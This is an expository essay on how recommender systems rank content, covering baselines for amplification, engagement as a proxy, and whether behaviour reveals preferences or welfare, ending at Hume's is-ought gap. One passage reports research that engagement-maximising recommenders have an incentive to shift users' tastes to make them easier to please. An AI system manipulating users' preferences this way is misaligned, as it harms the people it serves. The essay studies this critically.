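# Normative Standards for Choosing What Recommender Systems Should Amplify

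## What recommender systems do and what counts as amplification

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to view in full. The items may be posts, videos, songs, products or news stories. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, 2023) traces the first widely known large systems to Amazon in the late 1990s and Netflix in 2000. Most social media companies adopted them later. Twitter, now X, added a ranked feed in 2016. Until then, its users saw posts from accounts they followed and posts those accounts had retweeted.

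The order in which a recommender system shows posts matters because people stop scrolling before they have seen them all. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. A company that runs a recommender system therefore acts on some view, stated or not, about what should be more visible and what less. An amplification standard is a principle about what should be more or less visible, and why. It might be based on the good of the user or the needs of public debate.

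### From a pool of items to a feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps in a recommender system. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough search then picks candidates, because the full pool can contain billions of items, too many for a more thorough model to process in time. Ranking gives each candidate a numeric score for one user in one context. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for other goals, such as variety.

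According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May with the code for its "For You" feed, candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from a search of the whole platform for posts that match the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability of 15 actions. These include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post, as well as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

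Recorded behaviour of this sort is called engagement. According to Narayanan, the predictions are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Companies have larger goals, such as advertising revenue or users who keep coming back, but they have no good way to trace those goals to a decision about a single post. They use engagement as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for these goals because it gives them feedback on every item they show. How well engagement reflects what people want is a separate problem.

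The next step turns many predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of each behaviour)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the behaviours". Behaviours the company welcomes carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and sorts the posts by score.

Suppose a user has three candidate posts and the formula covers only likes, reposts and replies. In 2023 X published weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. The probabilities below are invented. The last column cuts the reply weight to 5 and keeps the other weights the same.

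| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political taunt | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Friend's baby photo | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Flood warning | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The taunt's first score is 0.5 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.06 = 0.88, which puts it at the top of the feed. With the lower reply weight, it drops to the bottom, even though the predictions about the user haven't changed.

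*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) correctly distinguishes predicting how users will react, which is forecasting, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. More data would improve the probabilities but would not settle whether a reply on X should count for 27 likes, as under the 2023 weights, or for ten. The paper also points out that a sum lets one behaviour make up for another at a fixed rate, so a post that nobody is likely to answer can still rank high if enough people are likely to tap "like".

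The change to the reply weight in the example is real. X's published figure fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5.0 in August 2026. Other weights keep changing too, so any such figure needs a date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code in December 2026, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72, compared with 0.708 for a like.

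Moehring and colleagues report that platforms often combine engagement predictions with two other kinds of prediction. One predicts how a user would answer a survey question about the item, such as "Is this item worth your time?" The other scores the item itself, regardless of who sees it, for how informative or toxic it is or how likely it is to be spam. Either can be added to the ranking score as a term with its own weight. A quality signal can also turn another term off. Mick describes a label for X posts that fish for replies, which stops predicted replies from counting towards the score, though he could not confirm that the last switch for this in the ranking code was on.

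Some platforms replace the explicit sum with a neural network that produces the score directly. The score still depends on engineers' judgment, because they first assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and the network learns from those values.

### Amplified compared with what?

In ordinary use, to amplify a post is to give it more reach. Keller (2021), in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, defines amplification as the features that increase people's exposure to content beyond what basic hosting and transmission would create, and concedes that the concept's boundaries are unclear. Anything posted on a busy website gets more readers than it would on a quiet one. Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, compares this to a noticeboard outside a village shop, which amplifies every notice pinned to it just because people gather there to read. He excludes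 this passive effect and uses the word only for active distribution.

Here, amplification means giving an item more visibility than it would have under a stated baseline, which is the ranking or rate used for comparison. Researchers have used or proposed several baselines, and the choice affects whether an item counts as amplified and by how much.

The most common baseline is a newest-first feed. Twitter's team, working with academics, randomly assigned about two million users to one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, with no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) similarly compared the rate of a type of content in X's "For You" feed with its rate in the newest-first "Following"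 feed, with zero per cent meaning equal rates. The main advantage of this baseline is that it is a real feed, so a researcher can open both feeds and count. But the accounts a person follows are partly the product of earlier recommendations, so the baseline still includes some of the recommender's influence.

Researchers need a different baseline on platforms where following matters little. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) ran automated accounts with set interests and used as one baseline the share of matching videos each account saw before the feed had noticeably adapted to it. For accounts with two interests, it also used the average rate from single-interest accounts. Both baselines come from TikTok's own recommendations, either at an earlier time or to other accounts, so they can be used to detect personalisation but not to determine what TikTok would show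 without ranking.

One could instead call a post amplified when more people see it than see the average post. This measure is easy to compute but hard to interpret because attention is so uneven. Narayanan cites a figure that 80% of tweet views go to the top 1% of authors. With a distribution like that, the average is far above what a typical post gets, so nearly every post counts as unamplified. A celebrity's posts would get more views than average under almost any ordering, including newest-first.

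Lazar's own proposal does not use a comparison feed. It measures a post's amplification on a scale from zero to one, based on how many users' shortlists include the post and how high it ranks on them. A post scores zero if it appears on no shortlist and stays wherever its author put it, and one if it tops every shortlist on the platform. The scale is useful for describing how far a company has pushed a post, but it does not specify how to weigh the number of users against rank, such as whether tenth place for a million people counts as more amplification than first place for a thousand. A middling value also does not show whether the post got more exposure than it would have had otherwise.

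The remaining definition starts from users. A common objection to audits is that a ranked feed partly reflects what people already like, so a high rate of some content need not be the algorithm's doing. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, build that objection into the baseline. They give each item a utility for each user, meaning how strongly it appeals to that user, and define a topic's relative utility as

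(sum of the user's utilities for items on the topic) ÷ (sum of the user's utilities for all items)

Amplification can be measured against the share a topic would have in what a user consumes if they were free to pick from the whole catalogue, with more appealing items more likely to be picked. If that share is 25%, the recommender amplifies the topic when the topic makes up half of what the user consumes through the recommender, and deamplifies it when the topic makes up 10%.

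They then simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics from far left to far right. When simulated users picked at random from the recommendations, extreme content became more common. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from roughly 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users picked what appealed to them, they never consumed extreme topics in greater proportion than those topics' relative utility to them. The same recommender seemed to favour extreme content in an audit that picked its recommendations at random, but deamplified that content for users with preferences. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer this as an existence proof from a deliberately simple model run with one set of parameters, and it should be treated as no more than that.

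The definition is hard to use outside a simulation because nobody observes utility on a real platform, and estimates of it have to come from behaviour that the recommender has already influenced. The definition also takes a person's existing appetite as the neutral point, so a feed full of conspiracy videos is not amplification if the person craves them. That may be a fair way to assign causes, but it doesn't settle whether the feed should be like that.

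The baselines can give different answers for the same post, so a critic who says the algorithm boosted it and a company that denies it may both have their numbers right. In a hypothetical case, a local reporter with 1,000 followers writes about a rail strike, and 900 people see the post in their ranked feeds. The platform amplified the post relative to a newest-first feed, which would have shown it to 400 people, but not relative to the platform's average post, which gets 2,000 views. On Lazar's scale the post sits just above zero, since millions of shortlists omit it. Under the utility-based definition, transport news is deamplified if it makes up 2% of what the post's readers read but would make up 3% of what they chose from the full catalogue.

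These results don't show whether the extra reach was good. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, people use "algorithmic amplification" both to describe and to condemn, and defining it as a departure from a baseline feed can excuse the baseline from scrutiny by treating it as neutral.

### Promotion, demotion and enforcing rules

Promotion raises an item's rank or shows it to more people. Demotion lowers its rank or leaves it out of recommendations without removing it from the platform. Since attention is limited, promoting some items pushes others down even if nobody chose to demote them.

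Demotion can drastically reduce a post's reach. Keller cites a Facebook experiment in which demoting posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false cut their views by 80% on average. The size of the effect is also hard to predict. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading from user to user, lowering each person's chance of seeing it by 10% barely changed its reach, but lowering that chance by 20% cut its reach tenfold. People may not notice that their posts have been demoted, because reach varies so much anyway. X has begun to address this with a page where people who post at least ten times a month can download a record of any labels on their account or posts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

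Lazar distinguishes moderation from curation, which can look the same from outside, by the platform's reason for acting. Hiding a post because its author broke a rule is moderation, while hiding a post that breaks no rule but seems undesirable is curation. Other scholars call both moderation, since both restrict what people see. Lazar's distinction is more useful here because the two acts need different justifications. A platform that punishes a breach has to show that there was one. If it demotes permitted speech, it has to explain why that speech deserves less attention, and an amplification standard is supposed to supply that explanation.

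### Declining to rank

Showing posts newest-first is also a ranking rule, and it favours accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which an account's visibility among its followers is proportional to how much it posts, so an account that posts ten times a day gets ten times the visibility of one that posts once. Moehring and colleagues point out that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour.

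Lazar concludes that for platforms "non-intervention is not an option", and builds a theory of communicative justice on that conclusion. Narayanan agrees that no design is neutral. By his account, Facebook's engineers preferred to rely on data so that they would not have to take a position on content. Relying on data could not make the system neutral, because someone has to set the weights in the ranking formula.

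Some ranking choices can be better than others even if none is neutral. A newspaper editor has to put something on the front page, but a true story is still a better lead than a false one. Without a neutral option, a company can't defend its ranking by saying "we did nothing", and we still have to compare the effects of different rankings. Newest-first might be the best choice by some standards, since users can understand it and a company cannot quietly tune it, but its supporters would need to argue for it on those grounds.

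### Standard, metric and policy

Disputes about feeds often confuse the standard, the metric used as a proxy for it, and the ranking policy used to raise that metric. Facebook's 2018 overhaul, which Narayanan reconstructs from leaked documents and the company's own descriptions, shows how the three differ. The standard was the company's stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The metric was "meaningful social interactions", a weighted total of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The policy was to sort posts by their predicted total, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster, with some tweaks for variety.

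Facebook's ranking once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and divisive content was gaining reach. It cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that the high comment weight backfired as well, because provoking people is a reliable way to get comments, but the leaked documents don't show whether it did.

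Someone unhappy with the result could object to the standard, the metric or the policy. They might disagree with the standard that a post about a cousin's holiday should rank above a newspaper article. They might think the metric is a poor proxy, since it counts both quarrels and congratulations as comments. Or they might object to the policy of sorting by predicted comments, because it gives publishers a reason to provoke arguments. Changing the reshare weight would not address the objection to the standard.

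A company may also weaken a policy meant for one goal because it hurts a metric for another. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model on users' survey answers to identify posts that were "bad for the world", and demoted those posts. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

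## What records of user behaviour can and cannot show

A company can defend ranking by engagement as follows. People click on what they want to see, so their clicks show their preferences. Satisfying people's preferences improves their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. The feed should therefore show each person whatever they are most likely to click on.

The argument moves from clicks to preferences, from preferences to welfare, and from welfare to what the feed should show. The first two steps are partly factual, so evidence can count for or against them. The last step is a moral one, and philosophers dispute what could justify it.

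Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a "revealed preference." The inference is so familiar that people make it without noticing. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts from seven social media platforms. The analysis measured engagement, but the headline refers to a "preference." Someone might click on a dubious story because they like such stories, because its title fooled them, or because they want to post a correction. Only the first of these reasons is a preference for lower-quality news.

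According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way to evaluate recommender systems treats behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction. In a typical test, a researcher hides some of each user's past clicks and scores the system on how well it predicts them. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) objects that such a test rewards a system for finding items the user found anyway. Suppose a reader would love a novelist whom no recommender has suggested to her. Her history contains no clicks on that novelist's books, so a system that suggests them scores worse than one that suggests her usual thrillers.

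### When people watch more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it elsewhere.

A simplified version of their model shows how a platform can make the host's mistake. Suppose that after each item, an impulsive user goes on to another with probability p, whether or not it is worth the time. The user then views 1/(1 − p) items on average. Each item takes time that would be worth 2 to the user elsewhere.

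| Feed | p | Average items viewed | Value of each item | Net gain per item | Net gain per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 |

The user spends five times as long on feed B as on feed A, so feed B ranks higher by time spent, even though it leaves them worse off than if they had never opened the app.

A user would keep returning to feed B only if they failed to foresee the loss. Kleinberg and colleagues give their users more foresight by dividing each one into two selves. An impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. A reflective self, "system 2", decides whether to open the app and, whenever system 1 has not already moved on, whether to leave. After each item, system 2 still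 wants more with probability q, which the paper calls "span". Each item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested, and the time it takes is always worth W elsewhere.

A session then has two phases. During the first, system 2 wants to be there, and the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring system 2 no value and still cost W each. Adding the phases gives

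average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net gain would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

The table below applies these formulas to invented numbers. Items are worth 4, time spent elsewhere is worth 2, and the user wants five items on average (q = 0.8). Only the moreishness of the content varies.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net gain |
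|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracks only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net gain of zero.

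Suppose instead that the company starts from the top row and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaving p at zero. The average session again grows to ten items, but the net gain is now 20. The company therefore records the same average session length for a user who gains 20 as for one who gains nothing.

The paper allows that engagement can be a good proxy for value to users. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement gets close to the best result for users. Moreish content can also be valuable. If funnier videos are both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable, making the feed funnier may benefit users up to a point and harm them beyond it. Even when users aren't acting on impulse, engagement can mislead if content takes longer to deliver less value. Someone who wants to fix a tap may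 watch six instructional videos because the platform never offered the short one that would have been enough.

This is a theoretical model, so it shows that long sessions can mislead but not how often they do. It also leaves out habit, because users' tastes stay fixed and each item is an independent draw from the same pool. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, so the failures it describes would not disappear if a company gave up advertising.

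Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. That seems right for the guest with the chips. It is less clearly right for someone who enjoys comedy every evening but believes, on reflection, that they ought to be reading history. It is a separate question whether a feed should be judged by considered preferences, the ones people would have with adequate information, options and self-control.

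### Two readings of the same log

A company cannot settle what people really want just by collecting more data on their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what that person would do in every situation.

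One model describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value to that person of each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

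Suppose Maya opens a video app every night at midnight and watches celebrity gossip until one. She may value the videos more than an hour's sleep and be choosing what she prefers. Or she may value the sleep more but always follow whatever is on the screen. Both explanations fit the app's log perfectly and predict the same behaviour tomorrow. But the app serves her well by lining up the next video only if she prefers the videos; if she would rather sleep, it should help her stop.

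More data would not remove the ambiguity. Suppose the app adds a bedtime lock and Maya switches it on. Most people would take this as a sign that she wants to sleep, but someone could still argue that she wants the videos and that switching on the lock was the mistake. To rule that out, we have to assume something plausible that her log can't show, something like "choices people make calmly in advance reflect their wishes better than choices they make at midnight".

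Survey answers have the same problem, because ticking "not worth my time" is also behaviour. To treat it as evidence of a preference, we have to assume that people answer sincerely and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour include some absurd ones:

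- The person has no preferences at all and just behaves this way.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

A sensible account of someone's wishes and biases must specify when each bias operates and how strongly, so it is probably longer. This last point is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

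Even given the theorem, some readings of Maya's log are more believable than others. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call "normative assumptions". They present the result as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. Every preference estimate a designer uses therefore contains an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to side with system 2 in their model, while a designer who ranks by predicted clicks assumes that no click is a mistake.

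### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter that compared the results of engagement ranking with what people say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, so a tweet's position didn't reveal which feed it came from.

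Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than tweets in the newest-first feed. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings varied within the newest-first feed), and 0.75 among political tweets. Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). The pattern was similar when the ratings came from GPT-4, a language model, instead of from readers.

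For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. By this measure, the ranked feed did only slightly better overall than the newest-first one, by 0.06 standard deviations, and its political tweets did worse, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

This is evidence against inferring preferences directly from engagement, at least for political posts, but it does not prove that the survey answers were right and the clicks wrong. People may say they want less political anger because it sounds respectable. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large national survey, and each person judged about twenty tweets one at a time, unlike the way people normally read a feed.

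Milli and colleagues then used participants' answers to rank the roughly twenty tweets each had rated. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, and partisan and hostile material than Twitter's ranking.

Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a feed that is less hostile but favours their own political side. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. However, that variant relies partly on a goal the researchers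 added, not only on what users want.

The paper presents this re-ranking as exploratory, and the tiny pool of tweets is a good reason for caution. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. People might welcome civil posts from political opponents if a platform searched all its posts for them.

### From preference to welfare

Even if a company knew exactly what its users prefer, it would still need a reason to think that satisfying those preferences makes their lives go better. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems lacks such a reason. The standard justification, as they describe it, is that a system estimates people's preferences and uses them to recommend items that are good for those people. On this view, a system is justified by its consequences for welfare, and welfare is measured by how far people's preferences are satisfied.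 They call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective".

Khosrowi and Beck complain that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say that most researchers never specify which preferences matter to welfare, and instead appeal vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Khosrowi and Beck therefore question whether recommender systems hold any genuine information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

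A click does not always show that the user benefited. One man clicks on an advertisement for a miracle diet because he wrongly believes that the diet works. A woman watches a harrowing report about a famine because she thinks people should know about it, not for her own benefit. Someone else looks up a former partner's holiday photos, knowing it will ruin the evening. All three clicks look alike in the data. A theory of welfare-relevant preferences would determine which of them count, perhaps by including only informed preferences, or only those that concern the person's own life. Without such a theory, a company could predict all three clicks perfectly and still not know whether it had helped anyone.

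Khosrowi and Beck criticise the use of predictive accuracy to justify the claim that recommendations serve users' welfare. Recommendations could still make people better off, just as a remedy can work before anyone knows why. But a company that makes this claim owes its users some explanation of what it means by welfare, which predictive accuracy does not provide.

### When recommendations change what they measure

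Recommendations also influence the behaviour that companies use to measure preferences. This happens in two ways, and one is much easier to correct than the other.

People can click only on what they see. Suppose someone likes football and cooking equally and clicks on 10% of posts about either. If the feed shows 60 football posts and 40 cooking posts, the log will contain six football clicks and four cooking clicks. A system that counts clicks will show more football the next day, and the gap will widen although the person's tastes haven't changed. Engineers can correct this by dividing each topic's clicks by the number of times it appeared, as long as both topics keep appearing.

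The harder problem is that a feed can change people's tastes. After a month of football posts, the same person may click on 15% of football posts and 8% of cooking posts. Those rates accurately reflect a real preference for football, but the feed helped to create it. Facebook (2021) published a theoretical model of this process, which assumes that people drift towards recommendations that already suit them a little. This drift is not a finding about Facebook's users. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) also models a feedback loop between ranking and user behaviour, and connects it to misinformation and polarization.

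A recommender system trained to maximise engagement over many months can score well by changing people's tastes so that they are easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that such systems have an incentive to manipulate preferences. It also argues that training systems to consider only the next click, as some researchers had proposed, can still cause undesirable shifts. The paper proposes estimating these shifts and penalising them.

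Recommender systems can change what people want, which is a problem for anyone who measures welfare by satisfied preferences. Suppose one feed turns people into football fans and gives them football, while another turns them into keen cooks and gives them recipes. Each satisfies the preferences it produced, so both get the highest score, and comparing them requires some other measure.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which is about AI systems in general, argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing. It proposes asking whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. These conditions are harder to measure than clicks, but judging systems by them doesn't automatically favour the system that has influenced people most.

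Influence on tastes is not always bad. Friends, teachers and radio stations change what people like, and many people are grateful for it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) argues that recommender systems shape who their users are, for better and for worse. A person who learns to love jazz from a music app has an induced preference and has probably gained from it. The feedback loop undermines a company's claim that it only gives people what they already wanted, but it does not show that the company has harmed them.

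### The case for trusting engagement

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) gives the best defence of engagement ranking. He argues that engagement stands in for larger goals, mainly retention, meaning that people keep coming back. In experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long run than newest-first feeds, and people spend 10% to 99% more time on the platform. In three-month experiments in 2020, newest-first feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

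Retention is better evidence of value than time spent. In the model of the two selves, system 1 can prolong a visit, but system 2 decides whether to make one. People who return day after day have had ample opportunity to notice how their previous visits went, so their return suggests they get something out of it. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) go further and call the choice to engage a strong indication of "genuine value". Several of them worked on Instagram's policies, so they had an interest in the question, but they also concede that engagement can favour short-term interests and sensational content.

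Retention can also correct some of the faults of engagement. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but according to Cunningham retention rose in the long run. In most of Facebook's experiments, showing people less clickbait and similar low-quality material made them more likely to return. Cunningham argues that immediate reactions are a fair test of a joke but a poor test of a factual claim, because a false headline can be as intriguing as a true one. People who feel cheated by what they clicked on may eventually stop using the platform.

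Even so, high retention does not show that a feed is good for its users or for anyone else. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user returns as long as the visit is no worse than the alternative, so a feed can retain people while giving them almost nothing of value. In practice, people also return out of habit or because their friends and customers are there, and a notification can bring them back before they have thought about it. Retention also does not measure harm to other people. Cunningham reports that abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship often keep people coming back, and that reducing them often hurts retention. A company that switched from clicks to retention might therefore remove clickbait while keeping the political hostility that Milli and colleagues found.

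The newest-first feed is also a weak baseline, because engagement ranking can be better than it and still be far from the best available. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and a third feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform just as much.

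Defenders of engagement are right that surveys have serious faults too. In Cunningham's experience, answers to questions such as "Was this worth your time?" mostly track engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative". Companies also try several wordings and choose between them by comparing the answers with their own measures of quality, so a survey can reflect the company's opinions as well as its users'. Arcamona and colleagues add that a company must guess the views of everyone who didn't answer from those of people who seem similar but may want different things.

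These faults are a reason to use surveys carefully, but some surveys work well. Facebook asked people whether they would like to see more posts like the one in front of them, and Cunningham reports that the answers apparently helped it raise retention and several measures of quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. The participants thought signals other than engagement had much unused potential, but that limits on the quantity and quality of the data made them hard to use at scale. Since clicks are plentiful and survey answers are scarce, a sensible use of surveys is to check when clicks are reliable.

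### Checks on a behavioural signal

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several checks of this kind. In the simplest, a designer looks at past experiments that raised engagement and sees whether people's reported satisfaction also rose. If it usually did, engagement is a reasonable guide for that product. If it usually fell, the designer should rely on engagement less. The designer should run the check separately for each kind of content, because averages can hide a conflict. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but disliked its choice of political tweets.

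A survey at the end of a session can show whether longer sessions are better. It should ask whether the session was a good use of the person's time, since someone can enjoy every video and still wish they had stopped sooner. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if people stay mainly because they are still interested, and eventually falls if they stay mainly because the content is moreish. Satisfaction that rises and then falls suggests content that is worth seeing but hard to stop watching.

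Designers can also ask people how much they meant to watch. If people want five items on average and view nine, the four extra items equal p/(1 − p) in the model, so the moreishness p is 0.8. The company should not simply minimise regret about extra viewing, because people who have deleted the app have none, but measuring it helps estimate how far to trust viewing time.

Designers can run some checks without a survey. They can count how many people open the app as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions are a bad sign if fewer people are coming, and average session length will hide that drop if it covers only those who came. Designers can also insert a suggested break. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, while people who were only hooked will tend to leave. Or they can remove breaks by switching on autoplay. If this adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science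 videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. A rise in the number of people choosing to add breaks to their own feeds is also a warning.

The choice of posts to analyse can distort these results. Cunningham points out that if a platform already demotes low-quality posts, the low-quality posts that still reach people will be unusually engaging. Among the posts people see, low quality will then seem to go with high engagement, even if the two are unrelated across all the posts the system could have shown. To avoid this, a designer should test a random sample of those posts. Showing some of that sample to users would also produce evidence about posts the recommender doesn't normally show.

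Detecting a change in tastes takes longer and requires a comparison group, such as the 1% of users Twitter kept on a newest-first feed. After a year, a company with such a group could show both sets of users the same varied selection of posts and compare what they choose. Because the company assigned users at random, a consistent difference would show that the ranking had changed what people choose. Whether the change was for the better would depend on what the company thinks its feed is for.

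## Whether facts about users can yield a standard: the dispute over Hume

A company that has run all of these checks knows what its users click on, what they say they want, which videos they regret watching and how a year of ranking has changed their tastes, but it still has to decide what the feed should promote. A critic with a perfect audit would face the same question. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, several studies show that recommender systems amplify some genres and creators and overlook others, but the studies give no guidance on what appropriate curation would be.

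Philosophers have long argued about whether facts alone could ever supply that guidance. The argument usually starts from a single paragraph by David Hume.

### Hume's complaint and a modern version

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that every system of morality he had read makes the same shift. The author first argues that God exists or makes observations about human affairs, using sentences built on "is" and "is not". Then, suddenly, every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume calls this change "imperceptible" but extremely important. He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so an author who uses it should explain how it could follow from relations that are "entirely different from it".

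Scholars disagree about what Hume meant. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, cite Rachel Cohon's view that his real point was that we don't acquire our basic grasp of virtue and vice by inference. The slogan that later readers took from the passage, "no ought from an is", is a claim about arguments, and we can assess it whatever Hume meant.

The slogan that facts alone never entail an "ought" is false if taken literally. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior gave several valid arguments that have only factual premises and an "ought" in the conclusion. One starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England and concludes that either this is so or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The argument is valid because a true statement stays true when you add "or" and any other statement to it. But someone who accepts the premise learns nothing from the conclusion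 about how to treat New Zealanders.

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, builds this observation into his own version of Hume's claim, that there are "no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion". A conclusion is relevantly normative if it has substantive implications for what ought to be the case in the situations the premises describe. Prior's conclusion has substantive implications for what ought to be the case only if tea-drinking is rare in England, but his premise is that tea-drinking is common there.

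Singer also proves this version, using a model in which each way the world might be is paired with each complete set of norms for acting in it. If a purely factual claim is true of a world, it is true of that world paired with every set of norms, so it can rule out worlds but not norms. When a valid argument has only factual premises that could all be true together, its conclusion holds in every pair where the premises hold, so accepting the conclusion rules out no further pairs. Someone undecided between two sets of norms before hearing the argument will therefore still be undecided afterwards.

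### The missing premise

The simplest argument for ranking by engagement has one premise:

1. Users engage most with gossip.
2. Therefore, the recommender should promote gossip.

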